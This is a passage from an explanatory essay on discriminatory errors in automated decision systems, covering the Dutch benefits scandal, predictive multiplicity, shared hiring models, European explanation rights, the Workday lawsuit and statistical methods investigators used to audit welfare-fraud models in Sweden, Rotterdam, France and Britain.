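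NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) lists divorces and the removal of children from their parents among the consequences of the clawbacks. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones in 2022 and found no sign that the scandal had made child protection measures more likely, but a 2025 inquiry concluded that it had led to forced separations. A comparison of averages can miss families in which debt was the deciding factor. Reading the individual files would help, but EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reported in September that a promised review of all the removal files would not go ahead for now. One couple it interviewed had only recently got their daughters, aged 12 and 13, back from a foster family.

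### What the model did and what the rules did

The model influenced which parents officials investigated, but it did not set the size of the debts. Until October 2019, the tax office and the highest administrative court read the law as all or nothing. A parent who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could lose the entire benefit for that year. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the state paid €10,000, and the parent could prove paying only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. If the benefit had been reduced in proportion to the proven costs, the parent would have owed €167, but under the all-or-nothing rule they owed the full €10,000.

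Officials also treated mistakes as fraud. The model scored applications for inaccuracy, and inaccuracies are often honest mistakes. But the tax office labelled many parents with large debts as guilty of "intent or gross negligence", and this label barred them from an ordinary repayment plan.

Officials found some of the victims without the model. In 2017 the Dutch National Ombudsman criticised the tax office's treatment of 232 families. The office had stopped their benefits because it suspected the childminding agency they used. The mother in the Hague case faced her first clawback six years before the model came into use. No published count seems to separate the parents whom the model selected from those whom officials found in other ways.

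An invented example separates the two causes. Suppose the model flags 2% of Dutch applicants and 4% of other applicants, and officials find a gap in the paperwork of half the people it flags. If each of these people loses €10,000, the average loss per applicant is €100 in the Dutch group and €200 in the other. If a proportional rule limits each person's loss to €167, the averages are €1.67 and €3.34. The second group loses twice as much on average under either rule, and only a change to the model or to the officials' choices could alter that. But the proportional rule would have kept a wrongful flag from ruining anyone.

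### Compensation and its errors

When the government decided in 2020 to compensate the victims, it expected several thousand, but more than 69,000 people applied. The agency in charge had assessed all the applications by the end of 2025, according to a letter to the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament. About 44,000 people received compensation of at least €30,000 each. The average was about €40,400 and the total paid was more than €1.7 billion, according to official answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the upper house. Around 60% of recipients got the minimum, so the others must have received about €56,000 on average.

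In June 2026, as NL Times recounts, the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 people who received these payments were not victims. The dispute concerns parents whose benefits the tax office had supposedly stopped without sending a letter. The government treated a missing letter as evidence of bias, because it left parents no chance to show that they were not committing fraud. Officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters, and government auditors confirmed in 2026 that the records of those letters were accurate. NRC's sources say that the responsible politicians blocked the use of the records because they feared seeming to treat parents unfairly again. The ministry did not explicitly deny the report, but said that nobody could give a well-founded number without reassessing every file.

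If NRC is right, at most 55% of the recipients were victims. The government had chosen to believe parents who had already suffered because officials refused to believe them, and a stricter standard would have turned away some real victims. The letters do not settle every case. A letter shows that a parent had a chance to respond, but the clawback that followed could still have been grossly disproportionate.

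Parents with larger losses can claim additional compensation, and many are still waiting. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reported in September that the foundation handling most of the backlog was completing about 300 claims a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027.

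### When equally accurate models disagree about one person

Comparing applicants by nationality would have exposed part of what went wrong in the Netherlands. Other harms to individuals do not show up in any comparison of groups, partly because developers can often build many models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2020) call this predictive multiplicity in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*.

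They start from a baseline model, *h*₀, and consider the set *S* of all models of the same type whose error rate is at most a small amount *ε* higher. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction could change if the developer replaced the baseline with one other model from the set. For *n* people with characteristics *xᵢ*,

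$$\text{ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)], \qquad \text{discrepancy} = \max_{h \in S} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \neq h_0(x_i)]$$

where **1**[…] equals 1 if the two models disagree and 0 if they agree.

Researchers trained simple models on the data ProPublica had collected about COMPAS, then compared the most accurate model with others that were at most one percentage point less accurate. Replacing the best model with just one of these could change the prediction for over 17% of defendants. For 44% of defendants, at least one of the other models made a different prediction from the best model.

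Two equally accurate models can disagree about many people because accuracy measures how many mistakes a model makes, regardless of who is affected. When two models give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that are each wrong about 35% of people could therefore disagree about as many as 70%.

Chance in the training data can have the same effect. For *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2024) drew many random samples from one set of training data, trained a model on each sample, and compared the models' predictions for each person. Their measure, self-consistency, is the probability that two of these models agree about the person. If *B*₁ of *B* models flag someone and *B*₀ do not, it is

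$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

If 100 models all agree about a person, self-consistency is 1. It falls to 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and to just under 0.5 if they split evenly. An even split makes the decision about that person little better than a coin toss, and Cooper and colleagues found people in standard research datasets for whom the models split almost evenly. They also found that most of these datasets showed only small differences between groups once they took this arbitrariness into account. They propose combining many models and having the system abstain when the models disagree too much. An organisation then needs another way to decide those cases, and a human reviewer may have no better information.

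Group error rates cannot reveal this kind of arbitrariness. In the earlier benefit office example, the model wrongly flagged 256 of the 2,000 honest people in group B. Another model could flag a completely different 256 without changing the error rate or the gap between the groups. By choosing one model over the other, the office would decide which honest people to investigate, probably without knowing it.

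Creel and Hellman (2022) argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* that arbitrary rules are a moral concern when they are applied so widely that they exclude the same person from a broad range of opportunities. They think an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong in itself, because an applicant who loses one job to an interviewer's odd preference can try elsewhere.

### Rejected by every employer

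Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 40% of qualified applicants. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 9,500. If they all use the same model in the same way, the chance is 40%.

| Number of different models among the ten employers | Qualified applicants rejected by all ten |
|---|---|
| 10 (one each) | 0.01% |
| 5 (two employers per model) | 1.0% |
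| 2 (five employers per model) | 16% |
| 1 | 40% |

Each employer wrongly rejects 40% of qualified applicants in every row, so an audit of any one employer would give the same result in all four cases. Qualified applicants also pass an average of six of the ten screenings in every row. With a shared model, though, 60% of them pass all ten and 40% pass none.

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a measure of how often different systems fail the same people. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share that independent errors would produce. A ratio of 1 means the systems fail the same people no more often than chance would predict. In the example of ten employers sharing one model, the ratio is about 3,800. In the paper's experiments, training systems on the same data reliably raised the ratio. The effect was generally larger for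 individuals than for groups, so comparing groups would have understated it. Building systems on the same underlying model had mixed effects.

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looks at commercial products that classify text, images and speech. Across 11 datasets, every available product misclassified some of the same inputs, and did so more often than if their errors were independent. Improvements to one product mostly helped people whom a competitor already classified correctly. The study did not cover hiring. The experiment by Bone and colleagues, in which all ten language models rejected the same 17.3% of applicants, is closer to hiring, but that figure includes applicants whom an employer would have had good reason to reject.

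A shared model can still help most applicants if it is more accurate. If it wrongly rejected only 10% of qualified people, the average qualified applicant would pass nine screenings instead of six, but one in ten would still pass none. Employers could reduce this risk by using different models or, as Creel and Hellman propose, by adding some randomness to their decisions. Either change might make an employer's choices slightly worse, and that employer would get none of the benefit.

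### Finding out that a model was used

A person can't escape a shared error by applying elsewhere and can only contest it. The first obstacle is a lack of information. In an example from Zuiderveen Borgesius, a bank refuses a loan on its website, and the customer sees neither the reason nor how often the system refuses other people. Few people have sued over hiring software, and Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) cites experts who think one reason is that many applicants don't know when employers use it.

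The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires organisations to tell people about certain automated decisions. Its Article 22 in principle forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make such decisions if the person consents, a contract makes them necessary or a law authorises them. When the organisation relies on consent or a contract, the person can demand that a human reconsider the decision.

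Governments disclose incomplete and uneven information about their automated systems. *Legal protection against algorithmic discrimination in Europe* (Xenidis, 2025) contrasts Finland and France. In Finland, public bodies must tell people when an automated system is used in a decision about them. In France, campaigners asked the family benefits agency about its risk score and received the code of old versions and a list of variables with parts blacked out.

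The EU's AI Act will require organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps to make a decision about them, including in hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. This requirement was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until then, a rejected applicant in Europe depends mainly on the GDPR.

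### Getting an explanation

A company that supplies a score can try to avoid explaining it by pointing out that its customer makes the decision. The German credit agency SCHUFA did this after a bank refused a woman a loan based on its score. SCHUFA told her the score and described in general terms how it worked, but withheld the details as a trade secret. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank would not have the information to explain it.

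The ruling narrowed a gap that Zuiderveen Borgesius had noticed in 2020, when Article 22 arguably did not apply if a bank employee refused a loan on a system's recommendation. A nominal human decision no longer exempts the score from the article. However, an outsider can't easily prove how much a reviewer relies on a score, and the rule may still not cover decisions by an official who also weighs other evidence.

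In February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the court ruled on what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that had produced her result. A complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her to what extent the result would have been different if her personal data had been different. A company that considers any of the information a trade secret must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

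Xenidis describes both cases as challenges to discriminatory credit scoring, but the rulings concern explanation and automated decisions rather than unequal treatment of groups. An explanation of one person's result can expose a mistake in the data and still reveal nothing about discrimination. Suppose a lender uses this rule and requires at least 60 points:

$$\text{score} = 20 + \frac{\text{monthly income in euros}}{100} + 2 \times \text{years at current address}$$

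An applicant with an income of €2,400 has lived at one address for nine years, but the lender's records show five. The applicant scores 54, and the lender refuses the loan. If the lender explains that three more years at the address would have been enough, the applicant can spot the mistake and have it corrected, which raises the score to 62. But the applicant cannot tell from this explanation that the rule lowers recent immigrants' scores, or whether years at an address predict repayment well enough to justify that.

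### When a prediction is merely wrong

Correcting a record is much easier than disproving a prediction. A parent can show invoices to prove entitlement to childcare benefit, but someone who is refused a loan cannot prove that they would have repaid it, because they never got the chance. A prediction can also be statistically reasonable but wrong about the person. Zuiderveen Borgesius imagines a firm that refuses loans to everyone in a postcode because 80% of the people there pay their bills late, which also denies loans to the 20% who pay on time.

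Discrimination law offers these people little, because it prohibits unequal treatment rather than error. If the punctual payers are spread evenly across ethnic groups, ages and sexes, refusing them is neither direct nor indirect discrimination. The law also would not prohibit a rule based on the customer's web browser, unless the browser was a proxy for a protected characteristic, and it generally would not prohibit a rule based on poverty. People who are treated differently by equally accurate models have the same problem, since they may have no characteristic in common.

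The law sets this limit because every lender makes wrong predictions, and a general right to compensation for them would make lenders liable for errors that no available method could have avoided. But when the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, the pattern may amount to indirect discrimination even though each separate error would not.

Other laws can help. The GDPR requires personal data to be sufficiently accurate, and governments must also follow principles of good administration. The children in the Hague case succeeded because the tax office had not properly considered their interests, and they did not have to show that a model had discriminated.

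### Showing discrimination

Someone who claims indirect discrimination in Europe must first show that an apparently neutral practice disproportionately affects a protected group. The organisation can then defend the practice as a proportionate means to a legitimate aim. A customer whose application was refused by a bank knows only that outcome, while the bank holds the records of every application. Even the bank may not know whether its decisions disproportionately affect a protected group, because data protection law restricts the collection of ethnicity and health data. The AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to look for bias, under strict conditions.

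The EU's equality directives do not ban discrimination based on age, disability, sexual orientation or religion in the sale of goods and services, as Xenidis points out. The European Convention on Human Rights bans discrimination based on an open list of characteristics, but the ban generally applies only where another Convention right is at stake. Organisations can sometimes bring cases that individuals could not. In France, groups have challenged the family benefits agency's risk score in the highest administrative court, alleging discrimination based on sex, age, disability and family status.

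The most important American case began in 2023, when Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and disabled, sued the software company Workday (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says its screening software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026). A shared model could produce such repeated rejections, but the number alone is weak evidence. If a typical applicant has a 2% chance of an interview for each job, 13% of applicants would get no interviews from 100 independent applications. At a 5% chance, fewer than 1% would get none.

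Like SCHUFA, Workday argues that it does not make the decisions. In 2024 federal judge Rita Lin let the case go ahead on the theory that the company may have acted as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she allowed applicants nationwide aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Claims Journal reports that in June 2026 she mostly refused to dismiss recent additions to the lawsuit. She allowed a claim that the software screens people out by "proxy indicators" of disability and illness, such as gaps in their employment history. She dismissed a claim on behalf of Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. The claims that the software discriminates against Black people, women and people over 40 are separate.

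None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminates. Workday denies the allegations and says that it tests its products rigorously and that the software "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That would not fully answer the claim about proxies, because an employer may regard steady employment as a qualification, and some applicants lack it because of illness. Surviving a motion to dismiss helps the plaintiffs mainly by letting them demand company records, which may show how the software treated other applicants.

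Individuals now have less help from the federal government in such cases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing the rules on disparate impact, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission later told its staff to close complaints based on disparate impact alone. The order did not repeal the law, so applicants can still sue, but they have to pay for lawyers and statisticians or find others to share the cost. They may also be able to sue under state law. Lin ruled in June that Workday can be liable under California law for screening people outside the state for jobs elsewhere, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters.

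## How discriminatory errors are detected

People who sue over a discriminatory system need evidence of how it treats others, and the evidence they can get depends on their access. An outsider may be able to test the software, obtain records of its past decisions or, occasionally, examine the model itself. Investigators have studied welfare-fraud models in Rotterdam, Sweden, France and Britain, with different access in each place.

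### Tests with known answers

One method is to give a system cases whose right answers the tester already knows, and count its mistakes for each group of people. The tester needs the software and suitable cases, but no records from the organisation that uses the software. Face recognition suits this method because a tester can be certain whose face is in a photograph.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from identifying them, so this result is weak evidence about police searches. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 identification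 algorithms on over 18 million photographs. In many algorithms, false positive rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100, while miss rates differed much less. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any gap. NIST has kept testing algorithms that developers submit, so police forces can compare products before buying one.

Small tests are harder to interpret. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) examines software that compares people walking past a camera with a watchlist. The 401 volunteers from the laboratory's test of police database searches each walked past police cameras in London or Cardiff about ten times. None was on the watchlist of 180,000 photographs, so every alert was false.

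| Threshold | False alert rate: everyone | Black women | White women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.93% | 10.24% | 0.24% |
| 45 | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.00% |
| 50 | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0.00% |
| 55 | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0.00% |

Some police deployments have used a threshold of 55. The laboratory considers the software equitable at that setting because the differences between groups are not statistically significant. But three people set off all seven false alerts at 55. The rate for Black women comes from one woman out of 60, who set off an alert on about half of her walks. Seven alerts are too few to show whether the groups differ, and the clear gap at lower thresholds makes a gap at 55 likely. Such a gap may matter little in practice if the watchlist is short. With 1,800 photographs instead of 180,000, the laboratory expects one false alert per 57,000 passers-by at this threshold.

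### How many people a test needs

Suppose a system wrongly flags 1% of honest people in one group and 2% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} \approx 2{,}300$$

people per group, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false positive rates. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. All 2,300 must be truly negative, meaning that they are honest claimants or are absent from the watchlist. Ten walks by one person count for much less than one walk each by ten people, since a face that the software confuses once will probably confuse it again.

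Data soon runs short when a test combines characteristics such as race, sex and age. Suppose that 4% of claimants are Black, half of those are women and a fifth of those women are over 55, so that older Black women make up 0.4% of claimants. If a fifth of all claims contain a mistake, an office would have to check more than 700,000 random claims to include 2,300 older Black women whose claims contain no mistake. A tester can deliberately recruit more people from a small group, as the National Physical Laboratory did, but probably only about 15 of the 60 Black women it recruited were over 42. A system could therefore treat older Black women much worse than other people without anyone being able to prove it.

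Testing many groups creates the opposite problem. Even if a system treats everyone equally, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of showing a difference. With *k* independent tests, the chance of at least one false finding is

$$1 - 0.95^k$$

which is 34% for eight tests and 64% for twenty. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. The laboratory ran eight tests at a threshold of 40 and did not correct for this. The difference in false alerts by ethnicity would easily survive the correction, since its p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) was below 0.001. The difference by ethnicity in how often the software recognised people who were on the watchlist would not, with a p-value of 0.043.

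The correction also makes real differences harder to detect. With twenty tests, the sample needed in the example above rises from 2,300 to 4,400 people per group. An organisation that wants to find no discrimination could therefore test many small groups and apply a strict correction. A fairer approach is to choose a few important comparisons in advance and treat any other surprising difference as a reason to collect new data.

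### Counting errors in an agency's records

Nobody has a large set of benefit claims known for certain to be honest or fraudulent, so investigators need another way to check welfare models for discriminatory errors. They can compare a model's predictions with what officials later found, which requires the agency's records and each person's demographic group.

Occasionally, a system's records are enough to show that it made errors. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) describes how Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The system raised over 900 alerts for one person's picture in five days. Nobody visits shops that often, so most of the alerts must have been false.

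An agency usually learns the outcome only for the people it investigates, who differ from the rest. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports reported that in Rotterdam, about half of the people in the model's training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% of people the city had picked at random. A researcher who used only the training data would greatly overestimate how common violations are and could not count the cases the model missed.

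Random checks fill this gap, as Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* shows. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency used a model to flag suspicious applications for a benefit that pays parents who stay at home with a sick child. The agency refused for three years to give the journalists information about the model, but they eventually got data from the agency's supervisor, which had concluded in 2018 that the model failed to ensure equal treatment. The data covered 6,129 investigations from 2017, of which 5,082 had been selected by the model and 1,047 at random.

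The random cases show roughly how large each group is among the 977,730 applicants and how many of its members make mistakes. The false positive rate of a group is then

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{s\,(1-v)}{1-b}$$

where *s* is the share of the group that the model selected, *v* the share of those selected who had made a mistake (the precision), and *b* the share of the group that makes mistakes according to the random checks. The journalists found these differences:

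| Comparison | How much likelier the model was to select them | How much likelier it was to flag them wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | over 1.5 times | over 1.7 times |
| Foreign background, compared with Swedish background | almost 2.5 times | 2.4 times |
| No university degree, compared with a degree | over 3.3 times | over 3 times |
| Below-median income, compared with above-median | almost 3 times | over 3 times |

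To check whether chance had produced these gaps, the journalists drew 10,000 new samples from the data, allowing the same case to appear more than once, and counted how often the difference was reversed. This method, called bootstrapping, doesn't assume that the data follow a particular distribution.

With only 1,047 random checks, the estimated difference between women and men in *b*, the share of applicants who make mistakes, could be wrong by about five percentage points if *b* is a fifth. But most applicants make no mistakes, so an error of that size would change 1 − *b* by only about 6%, far too little to explain a ratio of 1.7. The estimates of how many mistakes the model missed depend much more on *b*, so they are less certain.

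The journalists received a separate dataset for each characteristic and could not link them, so they could not examine combinations such as women with a foreign background. The recorded outcome was whether the application contained a mistake, intentional or not. In its public estimates, the agency counts any application with two or more wrongly paid days as fraud, which classifies almost a quarter of the faulty applications as fraudulent. With a threshold of four days, the share would be about 6%.

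### Why success rates can mislead

An outcome test measures how often the people a system flags have done something wrong. If investigators find wrongdoing less often among the women it flags than among the men, the system may be flagging women on weaker grounds. The test is popular because it needs records only of people the agency investigated.

In the Swedish data, the test gives the expected result for women, since the model was 1.08 times as precise for men. For people with a foreign background, it points the other way. The model was 1.20 times as precise for them as for people with a Swedish background, which could suggest that it treated them more leniently. Yet honest people with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The invented figures below reproduce all three Swedish ratios:

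| | Foreign background | Swedish background |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Honest applicants | 75,000 | 80,000 |
| Flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (precision) | 360 (36%) | 120 (30%) |
| Wrongly flagged | 640 | 280 |
| False positive rate | 0.85% | 0.35% |

The model flags so many more people in the first group that its slightly better precision makes little difference to honest applicants.

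An outcome test can also give the wrong result about whether groups faced the same threshold. Suppose an office investigates everyone whose risk of a mistake is at least 30%. In group A, everyone above that threshold has a risk of 35%. In group B, half of those above it have a risk of 35% and half have a risk of 75%. Investigators will find mistakes in 35% of cases from A and 55% from B, so the office appears to set a lower threshold for A even though it uses the same one for both groups.

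Now suppose the office lowers the threshold to 20% for group B only, which doubles the number of people it investigates in B by adding people with a 25% risk. The success rate in B drops to 40%, still above the 35% in A. By this test, the office still appears harsher on A, even though it is now openly harsher on B.

The test goes wrong because it averages the risk of everyone above the threshold, while discrimination shows in how the office treats people near the threshold. An investigator who has the scores can compare success rates among people just above the threshold. Even then, the result is reliable only if officials look equally hard for mistakes in each group.

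### The tests that agencies set themselves

An agency has the records that outsiders struggle to get, but it also decides what counts as passing. After its supervisor criticized it, the Swedish agency wrote a fairness procedure. A group fails the first step if its share of the model's selections is double or half its share of the random cases, or if the two shares differ by more than 30 percentage points. According to Lighthouse Reports, these thresholds would allow the model to select almost four times as many women as men.

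Only groups that fail the first step go on to the second, which compares a group's share of all the model's selections with its share of the correct ones. A group fails if the two shares differ by more than 10 percentage points, which is also a lenient threshold. A group that makes up half of the selections fails for poor precision only if the model is more than 1.5 times as precise for everyone else. A group that makes up a tenth or less would pass even if the model was wrong about every member it selected. When the journalists applied the procedure to the 2017 data, only people with higher education failed the first step, and every group passed the second.

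The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis, but argued that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inspection in June 2025. In September the agency replied that it had stopped using the model just over a month earlier, and in November IMY closed the case without ruling on whether the model had been lawful, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025). The agency told Computer Weekly that it had withdrawn the model to assess whether it complied with the EU's AI Act, according to *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. It had no plans to bring the model back, partly because employers now send it data on absences. The agency still uses risk profiles for other checks, and says it assesses AI systems for discrimination before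 use where there is a risk of it, according to Försäkringskassan's *Öka förmågan att använda AI och ny teknik genom datadrivet arbete* (2026).

In Britain, DWP released an internal assessment from February 2024 only after a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly, the assessment found "statistically significant" disparities in referrals and outcomes for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP has so many cases that even a trivial difference can be statistically significant, so the size of a disparity matters more. The department's later assessment of the advances model does give sizes. It also shows the weakness of outcome tests, because the model was about equally accurate for UK and non-UK nationals but referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often.

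When an official refuses a payment that the system referred, the referral counts as correct, so officials who trust the system too much will make it look more accurate than it is. Computer Weekly asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) whether it had assessed this automation bias, but had received no answer when it published *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. Hiding the score from officials should reduce the problem. DWP kept the model in use and promised to retrain it.

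### Changing one detail at a time

A paired test submits two cases that differ only in a group marker, such as the applicant's name. Anyone who can submit cases can run one without the organisation's cooperation. Researchers have used paired tests to show that human recruiters and GPT-3.5 favoured applicants with white-sounding names.

The analysis counts only the pairs in which the two versions get different results. If the marker had no effect, about half of these pairs should favor each version. If there are six such pairs, all six would favor the same version by chance only about 3% of the time, which is enough for statistical significance at the 5% level.

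A paired test can therefore be much smaller than a comparison of separate groups. Suppose again that a system wrongly flags 1% of one group and 2% of the other, and that whenever it flags the first version of a case, it also flags the second. About 780 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference, compared with a total of 4,600 people in two separate groups. But if random variation causes the system to flag only the first version in another 2% of pairs and only the second version in another 2%, the tester needs about 3,900 pairs.

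Paired tests do not show which of the two results was right. They can also miss indirect discrimination, because real women and men differ in more than the marker that the test changes. A model might give people lower scores for part-time work, which more women do, and a pair with identical working hours would not reveal it. Submitting invented claims to a welfare office could be fraud, so outsiders need a copy of the model to test it this way.

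### Examining the model itself

Lighthouse Reports obtained such a copy from Rotterdam after almost two years of requests. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam gave this level of access. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally included the data, without names or postcodes.

Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank about 30,000 people on welfare by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated around 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests, such as whether the person was a woman, and raised or lowered the person's risk score based on the results. Each tree corrected some of the errors of earlier trees.

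To isolate the effect of sex, the journalists made two copies of the data on 12,707 people. They listed everyone as a man in one copy and as a woman in the other, kept all other details the same and ran the model on both. They counted a person as flagged if the score would have been in the top 10% of the original data. The model flagged the female versions 1.25 times as often as the male ones. When they changed everyone's Dutch from strong to poor, it flagged people 2.22 times as often. Age had the largest effect of any single characteristic, and younger people scored higher.

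The journalists also compared real groups without changing anything, and the two methods sometimes gave different results. Parents were over-represented among the people flagged by a factor of almost 1.7. When they changed the data so that everyone had one child and left everything else the same, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the disparity therefore came from characteristics that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. The smaller figure is closer to what lawyers call direct discrimination, and the larger one to indirect discrimination.

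Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) tests the same model by changing one person's details. A typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam ranked 16,815th, where a higher number means a higher risk score, and people ranked above roughly 27,000th risked an investigation. Changing his sex to female raised the rank by 4,542 places. Adding two children, a recent break-up and trouble paying bills raised it by another 7,360, which put it above the threshold.

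Reading the code and data revealed flaws that counting outcomes could not have explained. Caseworkers could write comments about a person, but the model recorded only whether a comment existed, so "Shows no desire to achieve results" had the same effect as praise. The model had also learned its most influential pattern partly from people under 27, but the training data contained only 52 of them, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

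If none of the 315 characteristics tested had any effect, about 16 would still appear significant by chance. The journalists limited this problem by focusing on characteristics that the law protects or that were already part of the Dutch debate. A more serious limit is that the city withheld the results of its investigations, so the tests show whom the model flagged but not whether it was wrong more often about women or migrants. Changing one detail can also produce combinations that rarely occur in real life, such as a pensioner with a toddler, and a model's output for them may mean little.

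Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, before the journalists tested it. The city agreed with their overall findings, said its own tests had shown similar bias, and concluded that the language variables were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. The code already included a test for over-represented groups, but Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* notes that Rotterdam never ran it.

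France's family benefits agency, Cnaf, also told the newsroom that it had never audited its model for bias. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net analysed the model in 2023. Couturier wrote in a parliamentary question, *Procédures discriminatoires sur les algorithmes de la CAF*, that the group's report had accused the agency of discriminating against the poorest claimants. Since January 2026 the agency has used a new version of the model to look for claimants at high risk of large overpayments.

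Cnaf (2025) left sensitive variables such as gender and nationality out of both models, and cites this as evidence that they do not discriminate directly. Omitting these variables does not rule out indirect discrimination. An overpayment can be large only if the benefit is large, so the model will probably focus on the families who depend on benefits most. The agency says it looks for overpayments rather than underpayments because 90% of underpayments are corrected over time, compared with only 40% of overpayments.

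On 15 January 2026 Cnaf published the new model's source code. Outsiders can see from the code how the model uses each variable, but they need data on claimants and the results of checks to count errors by group. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) says that an internal study from 2025 recognised the model's discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net has given that study to France's highest administrative court, where it and other organisations are challenging the model. They expected a hearing in spring 2026, and the court does not seem to have ruled yet.

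### When nobody recorded the group

All of these comparisons require knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not record ethnicity. In Rotterdam, the journalists used Dutch language skills as a substitute. American investigators often estimate a person's race from their surname and address, with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The probability that a person with surname *s* who lives in area *g* belongs to group *r* is

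$$P(r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(r \mid s)\,P(g \mid r)}{\sum_{k} P(k \mid s)\,P(g \mid k)}$$

Here *P*(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and *P*(*g* | *r*) the share of the group's members who live in that area. The sum runs over all groups *k*, and the census supplies both figures. Suppose that 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and that a Black person is four times as likely as a white person to live in a certain area. The probability that someone with that name and address is Black is then

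$$\frac{0.4 \times 4}{0.4 \times 4 + 0.6 \times 1} = 73\%$$

Wrong guesses about people's group membership usually make a real gap in error rates look smaller. If the true false positive rates are 2% and 1%, the groups are equally large and the method assigns 80% of each group correctly, the measured rates will be 1.8% and 1.2%. An investigator would then need about 6,400 people per group instead of 2,300 to detect the difference.

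Guessing ethnicity from addresses can also exaggerate a gap, because addresses are linked to more than ethnicity. Suppose a lender refuses 20% of applicants from a poor district and 10% from a rich one, whatever their ethnicity. If 70% of group A and 30% of group B live in the poor district, the true refusal rates are 17% for group A and 13% for group B. An investigator who assigned everyone in the poor district to group A and everyone in the rich one to group B would measure 20% and 10%, a gap of 10 percentage points instead of 4. Using each person's probability of belonging to each group, instead of assigning them to one, reduces the error but does not remove it when the address itself affects the decision.

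Despite these errors, a settlement with the US government over housing advertisements requires Meta to use a version of this method to measure whether the adverts reach each ethnic group. Having no group data can be worse. When the insurer Allstate settled a case about racially discriminatory premiums, it could not notify the people affected, because it had no record of its customers' race.

### What legal investigators need

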